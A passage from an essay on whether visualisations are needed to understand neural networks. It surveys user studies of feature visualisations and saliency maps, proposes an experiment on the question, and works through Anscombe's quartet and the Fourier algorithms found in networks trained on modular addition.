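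Larkin and Simon compared two versions of a pulley problem. Two weights hang from ropes that run over and under three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the weights when nothing moves. The solution takes seven steps, each of which uses a few facts about how the ropes, pulleys and weights are connected. One version gave these facts as a list of 25 short statements. A solver who searches the list at each step has to consider 138 statements in all, counting repeats. The diagrammatic version grouped the facts by location. The solver usually finds the next fact at the place she has just reached or at one of at most two neighbouring places, so she hardly has to search.

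Larkin and Simon's diagrammatic version, however, was also a list of statements rather than a drawing, with letters from a to m marking the locations. Its advantage came from an index, and they note that a plain list requires a search only if it has no index. A program that stores attention weights in an array can go straight to row 5, column 4, so it has the same advantage without a picture.

Unlike an index, a diagram also helps people recognise patterns. Larkin and Simon point out that a viewer readily spots a smooth curve, a maximum or a sudden break in a graph, but not in a table of the same coordinates. This benefit depends on training. They suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may not know how to infer things from them, which would make the diagrams largely useless to them.

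Kulvicki (2009), in *Knowing with Images*, offers an explanation of why pictures are easy to use. Suppose a list gives the temperature at many points on a surface. To find out whether one region is warmer than another, a reader has to read the numbers and compare them. If the same data are in a shaded image, where darker means colder, she can see which region is lighter without working out either temperature. She can do this because the difference in shade carries just the information she wants, it stands out to her eye, and the link between shade and temperature is easy to learn. A list meets these conditions for exact values, but an image meets them at many levels of detail. Kulvicki accepts that the image can carry the same information as the list, so his explanation does not depend on density.

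Kulvicki's later essay *Images, Generally Speaking* (2014) shows that images also survive the loss of detail. A blurred photograph is still a picture of the same scene, only less precise, whereas a blurred inscription becomes nonsense. His slogan is "Parts of images are images of parts", where a part can be a coarser version of the whole as well as a piece of it. This makes images useful to people who don't yet know how much detail they need.

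Some pictures are nevertheless hard to read. *Diagrams in biology* (Perini, 2013) describes a study of ATP synthase, an enzyme that cells use to store energy. The biologists averaged many microscope images of the enzyme and showed the result as smooth shading. The eye can't judge shades well enough to find the enzyme's outline, so they drew contour lines on top. The lines carry less information than the shading, but they crowd together where the signal drops, which makes the edge clear.

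### Free rides

A diagram sometimes shows a conclusion that nobody derived. Suppose a student draws circle A inside circle B to record that all As are Bs, then draws circle C around B to record that all Bs are Cs. Circle A is now inside circle C, so her drawing also records that all As are Cs. If she had written the two facts as sentences, she would have had to infer the third. The logician Atsushi Shimojima calls such conclusions free rides. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy, whom Coppin and colleagues quote, attribute them to the constraints a diagram has as a physical object. If these match the constraints on the diagram's subject, the viewer can read the conclusion off the diagram.

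Giardino (2013), in *Towards a diagrammatic classification*, considers it misleading to say that diagrams produce such conclusions "for free", because people need complex cognitive abilities to interpret them. The student's friend has to know, for instance, that a circle inside another means "all". Giardino also reports an argument by Keith Stenning and colleagues that diagrams are easy to reason with partly because they can express less than sentences. The student can't draw her three circles without showing whether A is inside C, but she could write sentences that leave this out.

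A free ride can also lead to a false conclusion. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, because a programmer could reorder the heads, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. But when a tool displays the heads in a grid, head 3 appears next to head 4, and a viewer may suppose that they are related.

Free rides are also possible without sight. Coppin and colleagues argue that text descriptions of charts deprive blind readers of the relations between values, and they propose replacing the descriptions with sonification. Someone who hears three rising share prices as three rising tones also hears that the third price is higher than the first.

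### A head that attends to the previous token

Attention plots are a simple test of these ideas. Suppose a language model reads "The cat sat on the mat" as six tokens. The model is predicting the next token, so a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The table gives invented weights for one attention head. Each row shows how much one token draws on the tokens in the columns (whether such weights explain the model's output is a separate question).

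| | 1 The | 2 cat | 3 sat | 4 on | 5 the | 6 mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 cat | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 sat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 on | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 the | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 mat | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A reader can look up any weight in the table to two decimal places. The same would be true if the 36 numbers were in a single list, row after row, but the pattern would be much harder to find. Apart from the 1.00 at the start, the large weights would be the 7th, 14th, 21st, 28th and 35th numbers. To interpret the spacing of seven, a reader would have to work out that each row had six entries, and for a text of seven tokens the spacing would be eight. The pattern is easier to see in the table because each number's position stands for a pair of tokens,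 which already makes the table a visual representation by Perini's definition. Kulvicki similarly rearranges a list of temperatures into a four-by-four grid, which makes it easier to see which places are next to each other.

A heat map of the table would have a dark stripe just below the diagonal, from the second row to the sixth, and one more dark cell in the top left corner. A viewer would notice the stripe at once. Whoever draws the map only has to shade one row at a time, and the straight line appears without her having to work it out. The map is less precise than the table, since few people could tell 0.88 from 0.87 by its shade. Describing the stripe in words loses more. The description would convey the pattern to a blind researcher or someone on the telephone, but nobody could recover the weights from it, and it means little to a person who doesn't know what the rows and columns stand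 for.

The shortest form is the rule that row $i$ peaks at column $i - 1$ for every $i$ from 2 upwards. It is the only one of these forms that applies to other texts, so a researcher can't establish it from one table and has to check it on more texts. The rule leaves out the first token because no token comes before it, so its weight must all go to itself.

The rule also omits the size of the peaks, which is more serious. Suppose the last row were 0.16, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.16. It would still fit the rule, although the token would be drawing on the whole text almost equally. A heat map would show this, unless the plotting program rescaled the shades so that the largest weight in each row was always the darkest. The researcher could also fix the omission by adding to the rule the average of the five weights along the stripe, which is 0.886 in the table. AI-written descriptions of features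 also leave out details to stay short.

### From six tokens to a thousand

A transformer with 144 heads that reads 1,000 tokens produces $144 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 144$ million attention weights, or about 72 million after the mask removes those for later tokens. Reading these at one per second without a break would take more than two years. All the weights are available as numbers, but nobody could find the stripes by reading them.

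Heat maps work better, but they also lose detail. If a tool shows the 144 heads as a grid of 12 by 12 thumbnails on a screen 2,160 pixels high, each thumbnail is at most 180 pixels tall, and each pixel covers about 31 entries. If the tool averages those entries, the stripe fades to less than a fifth of its strength. Each pixel is also more than five tokens wide, so a head that attends to the previous token looks almost the same as one that attends to the current token. The shrunken image still shows the broad pattern correctly, as Kulvicki's account would predict, but a researcher who needs to see a one-token difference has to enlarge the heads one by one.

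The rule is as short as it was for six tokens. A program can average the 999 weights just below the diagonal in each head and sort the 144 averages into a list that a researcher can read in a few minutes. It also separates the two kinds of head that look alike as thumbnails. But it measures only a pattern that someone has already thought of, as does the program that would rank heads by their links between sentences.

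## Whether pictures help people predict what a network does

If understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour, researchers can measure how much a picture helps. They show people the picture, ask how the network will respond to a new input, and compare the answers with what the network does. Most of these experiments have compared one picture with another or with no help. The few that have compared pictures with words are the most direct tests of whether people need the pictures.

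### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiments on whether feature visualisations help people predict activations inside a network. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common design for image classifiers. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant had to choose which of two photographs also strongly activated that unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

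The first experiment had only ten participants, but the differences were large. Accuracy was 82 percent with synthetic reference images and 92 percent with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. With no reference images, accuracy was close to chance. Participants were also more confident with the photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72 percent with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of all eighteen images, accuracy fell to 64 and 73 percent, which supports Offert's advice to show many images.

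The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs. Both kinds of reference were pictures, and participants who saw neither had no other information about the unit, so their low scores don't show how well they would have done with a sentence such as "this unit responds to striped fur".

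### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had recommended synthetic images partly because a photograph can leave the cause of an activation unclear. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic images help people identify the cause. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so they were predicting the effect of an intervention.

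The study used 323 online workers, with results from 50 for each type of reference image. Accuracy was 67 percent with synthetic images (feature visualisations), and between 66 and 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no reference images it was 60 percent. People could beat chance without any information about the unit because some patches cover more interesting things than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave an accuracy of about 63 percent. Accuracy with feature visualisations was therefore about 7 percentage points higher than with no pictures, and about 4 points higher than with that rule, which ignores the unit. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers.

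Larger networks have not proved easier to understand in this way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the task with two photographs to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine image classifiers. The classifiers had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and some were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for all nine. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old.

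They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The easy version used the test photographs that activated the unit most and least in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The harder version used photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes can reveal little about its other activations in the worst case, and these results suggest that people have the same trouble with real units.

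*Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of this group's work, concludes that feature visualisation conveys no more to people than simple baselines do. That is a fair conclusion about the method, but it doesn't extend to pictures in general, because the baselines that matched or beat the synthetic images were also images.

### Predicting the classifier's output

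In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether saliency maps teach people to predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people for three separate tasks. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five photographs together with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. Some participants saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, when a map could have given away the answer for one photograph without teaching anything about how the classifier works.

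One group studied maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier. If having any map made people pay more attention, this group would have improved too. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the classifier | Plain derivative map | GradCAM map |
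|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62 | 59 | 66 | 82 |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75 | 77 | 85 | 83 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 56 | 60 | 54 |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. GradCAM maps showed this clearly, and participants who studied them predicted its answers much better. The plain derivative map helped most with the leaves. Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of map, and none helped with the foxes, where half the photographs were ones the classifier got wrong. Common measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful.

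Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. A bright patch over the snow is enough to suggest a rule, but one over an ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes.

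Saliency maps leave this information out, but a few words might supply it. In the husky experiment, a sentence saying that the classifier relies on snow might also have been enough, since anyone who reads it can apply the rule at once. No group in the experiment received such a sentence, so the results show that some pictures teach people something true about a classifier, but not that people needed a picture to learn it.

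### Right predictions and wrong ones

People also want explanations to help them notice when a network is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Some explanations were heat maps, from GradCAM or a classifier called BagNet. Others matched parts of the photograph to patches of training images, which the classifiers ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use as typical examples of each class. Many of the studies used bird photographs and withheld the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

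In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With GradCAM maps of birds, they accepted 72 percent of the correct predictions and 67 percent of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, they had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may trust a computer's predictions even without a picture.

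In the other main task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With GradCAM maps of birds, participants scored 71 percent when the classifier was right and 26 percent when it was wrong. The maps therefore did not help participants find the right answer when the classifier was wrong, which is when a user would most need help.

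In another BagNet result, the format itself seems to be the problem, which is rare. BagNet makes a heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map, and predicts the class with the highest total. To identify its prediction, participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They identified it for 50 percent of the birds that BagNet had classified correctly and 30 percent of the others. Printing the four totals as numbers would have given them the answer every time, though it would not have shown where the evidence was.

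The studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues simplified those explanations considerably. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises them for hiding the activation values and grouping the patches by class, which many such classifiers don't do. It also argues that people's ratings are unreliable when they have to put a fine-grained number on a vague concept. The criticism is weaker for the heat maps and doesn't apply to questions with a right answer.

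### Words, pictures or both

Saliency maps are the best-known way to explain images to doctors, but networks can now also produce written explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each participant saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a GradCAM saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were correct 70 percent of the time.

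Written explanations made participants rely on the system too much. Adding a saliency map reduced this, and the combination was the most useful format. The effect also depended on whether the explanation's content was correct, which three radiologists had rated beforehand. An explanation full of errors hurt performance when the system's suggestion was right, and a medically accurate one tended to mislead people into agreeing with the suggestion when it was wrong.

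The map made up for a weakness of the texts, but this is weaker evidence for pictures than it first seems, because the two formats carried different information. The texts described the location, size and severity of what the system had found, and how certain it was, while the map showed only which regions had influenced the classifier. The two were also produced differently. Kayser and colleagues had trained the system to write explanations on sentences from real radiology reports, so it could sound like a radiologist even when it was wrong. The over-reliance may therefore be due to fluent medical prose rather than to text in general. A plain list of the regions and their influence, which is also text, might not have had the same effect.

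Also, the study measured the accuracy of diagnoses rather than understanding of the network. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like can reject a wrong suggestion without learning why the network made it. Kayser and colleagues chose this measure because they were studying how AI systems can support doctors.

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison of formats, though for Bayesian networks rather than neural networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on others. In one of the paper's examples, using a certain sunscreen and visiting a certain beach can each cause a fictitious skin condition, and visiting the beach also makes people more likely to use the sunscreen. People often find it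 hard to work out how observing one variable changes the probability of another.

Nyberg and colleagues explained these changes in words, in pictures or in both, and gave almost identical information in each format. For example, where they wrote that an observation "moderately increases" a probability, they coloured that observation a matching shade of green in the picture. They also animated the arrows between variables to light up in the order the text described. They divided 124 lay people among four groups, including one that saw the diagram without an explanation, and paid a bonus for each correct answer.

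Words, pictures, and the two together all improved people's answers to questions about the effect of an observation, the paths that enabled it, and how observations changed each other's effects. The combination was better than words alone for questions about paths, and better than pictures alone for questions about the size of an effect. This makes sense, because arrows on a diagram are easy to follow, and with a phrase such as "moderately increases" readers don't have to match a shade to a colour scale. The main findings did not include an overall difference between words alone and pictures alone, although with about 31 people in each group the study could have missed a small one.

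Even this experiment does not show whether people could do without pictures, because every group saw the diagram of the network, and the verbal explanations described arrows that people could see in it. The test also mostly measured reading rather than understanding. Of the 27 questions that depended on the explanations, people could answer 24 by finding the right phrase or colour, and only three required an inference about a new observation. Someone could therefore score well without being able to predict much beyond what was in the explanation.

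Pictures can also differ from one another as much as they differ from words. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) turned explanations into simple line drawings. To explain why a classifier labelled a face as surprised, for example, their program draws the raised eyebrows and open mouth, where a saliency map would put a coloured blur over them. They report that people interpreted the sketches more quickly than saliency maps, and that sketches of skin lesions better supported diagnosis by lay people.

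The sketches supply some of the "what" that Colin and colleagues found missing from saliency maps. But the program draws what fits the label and a set of human concepts, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this does not reveal the classifier's mechanism. A reader may therefore quickly understand what the classifier concluded and why a person might agree, but learn little about how the classifier reached that conclusion.

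### Feeling and score

How well people think they understand an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it. Participants in the studies by Kim and colleagues rated their understanding of the explanations on a scale where 3 was fair and 4 was good. The average was 3.7 after the instructions and 3.8 after the task, but fell to 3.5 once they had seen their scores. Several commented that they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. They still liked having explanations, and would give them up only if the other system were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate on average, and 10.9 points in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

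Pictures can also help people more than they seem to. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were and gave them a neutral rating on average, yet they used the images to predict activations well above chance. Some participants found the images exhausting. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly. Four participants reported that their gut feeling was more reliable than further thought, so some of the benefit may have come from recognising a resemblance they could not have described.

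People in that study were both more confident and more accurate with photographs, so their confidence was somewhat informative. But researchers have to measure both to know when they agree. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work by Peter Hase and others, who found that people's preferences among explanations did not match how well they could predict the model. Many studies of explanation formats, particularly for systems that recommend products or courses, mainly measure trust and satisfaction. Their results may help a designer who wants people to accept a recommendation, but they aren't evidence of understanding.

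### Short tasks and long research

Most of these participants were lay people who spent only a few minutes on the task. The experiments by Colin and colleagues took five to eight minutes. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which reused the task with covered photographs to test a newer kind of feature visualisation, had 191 participants who each took about seven minutes. An interpretability researcher may spend weeks on one part of a language model, and can ask for another plot when the first is unclear and test a guess before relying on it. A picture that doesn't help a lay person in a few minutes might therefore still help a researcher.

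Expertise could help or hinder prediction. *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) included it as a variable in a comparison of formats. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and participants familiar with convolutional networks, but with only 23 people, they could have missed a fairly large one. Their task also gave experts little chance to use what they knew, since anyone can match a photograph to similar ones. Researchers need their training for other work, such as deciding which unit to examine and what would count as evidence against a hypothesis.

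The results are also hard to apply to language models, since nearly all the neural networks in these experiments were image classifiers. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, which suggests that people benefit from seeing real examples of what activates a unit. For a language model, those examples would be passages of text, so the same result could be a reason to read them.

### An experiment on necessity

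None of these experiments could have shown that people need pictures, because none compared people given a picture with people given the same information without one. A better test would ask researchers who work on language models about attention heads or features they had not studied before. For each one, a program would present the same array of numbers as a plot, a table on which the researcher could run calculations, sentences in a fixed template, or sound.

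A second program should be able to recover the array from every version to the same precision. Otherwise a difference in scores might come from a difference in information, as may have happened in the study of chest X-rays. A short caption such as "attends to the previous token" would fail this check. The experimenters could still include captions as a separate condition, to find out how much people's scores drop when they get only a summary.

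Each researcher would use every format, on different heads or features and in random order, so that differences in ability would largely cancel out. She would have days to work on each. She would then predict activations for new texts, both ordinary ones and those that activate the feature most, and how the model's output would change if someone switched the feature off. The experimenters would check her predictions against the model's actual activations and outputs, so nobody would have to judge whether her explanation sounded convincing. She could also rate her own understanding, but the experimenters would report those ratings separately.

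The experimenters would need to test people repeatedly, because a single test cannot distinguish a picture that people need from one that saves them time. Let $A_{\text{picture}}(t)$ be the average accuracy of researchers who have worked with the plot for time $t$, and $A_{\text{other}}(t)$ their accuracy with another format. The gap is

$$G(t) = A_{\text{picture}}(t) - A_{\text{other}}(t)$$

Suppose that after an hour researchers score 80 percent with the plot and 65 percent with the table, and after three days they score 85 percent with both. The picture was convenient but not necessary, because the gap closed with time. If the gap were still 15 points after three days and neither score was rising, that would be evidence that these researchers needed the picture in practice. If they did better with the plot at first but worse with it later, that would suggest that the picture gave them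 a quick impression that later held them back.

To conclude that there is no gap, the experimenters would need enough data to rule out a gap that matters. With accuracy near 80 percent, 500 predictions in each format would give the difference to within about 5 percentage points. Twenty researchers could each make 25 predictions per format. In practice the experiment would need more predictions, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and so do answers about the same feature.

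A persistent gap might still be due to training, since most interpretability researchers have practised with plots for years and hardly anyone has practised with sound. The experimenters could reduce this problem by training everyone in all the formats and by recruiting blind researchers who already work without a screen. Participants who were forbidden to draw plots from the table could still imagine them, so even if the gap closed, that would not show that people can do without spatial thinking.

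Even a well-designed test of this kind would specify which head or feature to study and what to predict about it, so it could not measure how much pictures help people notice things they did not expect.

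## Whether looking finds structure that no one thought to test for

Tamara Munzner, a computer scientist who studies visualisation, argues in her textbook *Visualization Analysis and Design* (2014) that pictures suit problems people can't yet specify. If people know exactly what to ask of a dataset, a program can compute the answer, but otherwise they have to look at the data until a question occurs to them. Munzner accepts that the need for pictures may be temporary, since people often learn from a display what they could automate.

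### Four datasets with the same statistics

The best-known example is a set of four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (1973). Each has eleven pairs of numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all four, the average of $x$ is 9, the average of $y$ is 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$. Their scatterplots look nothing alike, but an analyst who computed only these statistics would think the datasets nearly interchangeable.

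| Dataset | What the scatterplot shows | A calculation that would also show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points scattered around a sloping line | None needed, since the statistics describe it well |
| 2 | A smooth curve | Adding a term in $x^2$, which fits almost perfectly |
| 3 | Ten points on a line and one far above it | The largest distance from the fitted line |
| 4 | Ten points with $x = 8$ and one with $x = 19$ | A count of the different values of $x$ |

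The last column shows that the plots are not necessary in principle. But each calculation detects one kind of irregularity, which the analyst has to think of beforehand, whereas she can draw the same scatterplot every time and notice whichever irregularity is there. Anscombe recommended both calculating and plotting.

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether having a question in advance keeps people from looking at their data. They made up the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people so that plotting one against the other shows a waving gorilla. Some students had to test three hypotheses, for example that men and women differ in their average number of steps. Others only had to say what they concluded from the data. Among 33 students, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for those without a hypothesis. Students with hypotheses often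 didn't plot the data, because they could do the tests without it.

With so few students, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The dataset also favours pictures, since Yanai and Lercher hid one in it. Still, the gorilla was the most important thing to know about these data, because it shows that they were made up. Yanai and Lercher also warn that people easily see patterns in random data, so a pattern found by looking still needs a test. Neural networks don't contain planted pictures, so better evidence comes from a case where researchers found something real in one and then tested it.

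### Addition on a circle

Researchers have examined few networks as closely as those trained on addition modulo a prime number $p$. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 at $p$, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. With $p = 7$, for example, $3 + 5 = 1$. The network receives the two numbers as tokens, and nothing in the tokens indicates that 4 comes after 3. During training, it learns an embedding, or list of numbers, for each token.

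A circle is a convenient arrangement for these embeddings. If the numbers lay along a line, adding 1 would mean a small step from 5 to 6 but a jump back across the whole line from 6 to 0. On a circle, adding 1 is the same turn everywhere. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the maps that place the numbers at equal angles. For a number $x$, such a map gives the point

$$(\cos(w_k x),\ \sin(w_k x)), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

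where the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes.

With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, which is 51.4 degrees after a full turn, the position of 1. The network doesn't store angles, only their sines and cosines, but it can combine these by two trigonometric identities. If the inputs are $a$ and $b$, and their angles are $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, then

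$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 3 and 5, the first identity gives $(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) = 0.62$, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees.

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. In the example, the correct answer, 1, scores 1.00, while 0 and 2 each score 0.62. With $p = 113$, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score to tell them apart reliably. Adding the scores from circles with different frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others. With $p = 7$ and the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the correct answer totals 3 and every wrong answer totals $-0.5$.

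Training only rewards right answers, so it is less obvious why it should produce circles. Researchers attribute the circles partly to weight decay, a pressure that keeps the weights small. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates a simplified version of training and obtains what appear to be circles of equal size in planes at right angles. But researchers proposed such explanations after they had seen the circles.

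### Who saw the pattern

*Grokking* (2022), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, contains the first plots of the circle, made by applying t-SNE to the output-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers formed a ring, but not in counting order. To bring out the structure, the researchers joined each number to the one 8 greater. This can help because neighbours on the circle need not be consecutive numbers. With $p = 7$ and $k = 2$, for example, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so neighbours differ by 4 modulo 7. A viewer who expected neighbours to differ by 1 might have seen only a ring with jumbled labels.

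*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of networks that had learned to answer new examples, and found circles. It also studied a simpler network whose embeddings had two numbers each, so a plot could show them in full. These plots showed where the embeddings lay, but not how the network used them to add.

Neel Nanda worked that out while studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does very badly on all others, then much later suddenly begins to answer the others correctly. In his first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he credits Tom Lieberum with noticing that the activations and weights were strongly periodic, rising and falling at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Nanda illustrates this with heat maps that have one cell for each pair of inputs, and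 gives the periodicity as his reason for trying Fourier analysis. So the clue came from periodic activations, which are easy to see in a heat map, rather than from the ring.

Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he needed "a week and a half of staring at the weights" to find the algorithm, and another week or two to refine it. A researcher he knows at DeepMind came up with the same algorithm independently, which Nanda takes as a sign that anyone who engaged with the problem might have found it. This doesn't settle whether a mathematician could have derived the algorithm without seeing any activations.

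Another researcher, Eric Michaud, computed the axes of the circle from a trained network and plotted the untrained embeddings on them. The untrained embeddings already formed something like a circle. Nanda thinks this favours the idea that training strengthens directions that happened to suit the task from the start, though he considers the evidence fairly weak.

### Testing the algorithm

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied it to the embeddings of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Without periodic structure, all 56 possible frequencies would have had about the same strength. Only six were strong, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.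 Networks trained from other random starts use other frequencies.

The rest of the network also fit the algorithm. For 433 of the 512 units in the hidden layer, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 percent of the unit's variation. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores.

Nanda and colleagues then used ablation, removing parts of the network's computation to see what changed. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest had been mostly noise. They also identified ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

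Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues show that the network had learned it gradually, which an ordinary training plot had hidden. In that plot, accuracy on new examples stays low for thousands of passes through the training data, then climbs steeply after about 10,000, so the learning looks sudden. They instead measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve somewhere between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new examples was still low. That accuracy rose only when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

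*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) started from this result. It looked for the same computation in a network that produces images, and checked the trigonometric identities with the same kind of Fourier analysis. The researchers already knew to test for periodicity, so they didn't have to discover it.

Jason Gross and colleagues wanted a stricter test of understanding than ablation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Anyone can prove such a limit without understanding the network by running it on every input, but this takes a lot of computing. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A researcher who knows how the network works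 can shorten the proof by dealing with many inputs in one step, but the proof may then guarantee a lower accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of it led to better guarantees. A computer can check such a proof without a picture, and its length doesn't depend on what a viewer finds convincing. The main difficulty is that networks also contain small irregularities with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each could have, and these allowances add up.

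### Two algorithms with the same circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with ordinary attention and transformers with fixed attention weights on addition modulo 59. The second kind couldn't use attention to perform the multiplication of inputs that the trigonometric identities require. Principal component plots of the embeddings usually showed circles in both kinds.

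The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other used what they call the pizza. It averages the two embeddings, $E_a$ and $E_b$, which gives the point halfway between them:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum by finding the line. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$ again, the pairs 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 2 and 6 all add up to 1 modulo 7. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies at 205.7 degrees, 0.62 from the centre. The midpoint of 4 and 4 lies in the same direction at a distance of 1, and the midpoint of 2 and 6 lies on the same line, 0.22 from the centre on the opposite side.

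The pizza algorithm works less well when the midpoint is near the centre, where the lines for different sums are close together. Its score for the right answer therefore depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, unlike the clock algorithm's. Zhong and colleagues saw this in a heat map of those scores, with a row for each difference and a column for each sum. Each row was nearly uniform in the network with fixed attention, but not in the other network.

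They then turned what they had seen into two measurements:

- Gradient symmetricity compares the derivatives of a score with respect to the two embeddings. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the pizza algorithm should give a value near 100 percent. The network with fixed attention scored 99 percent and the other 33 percent.
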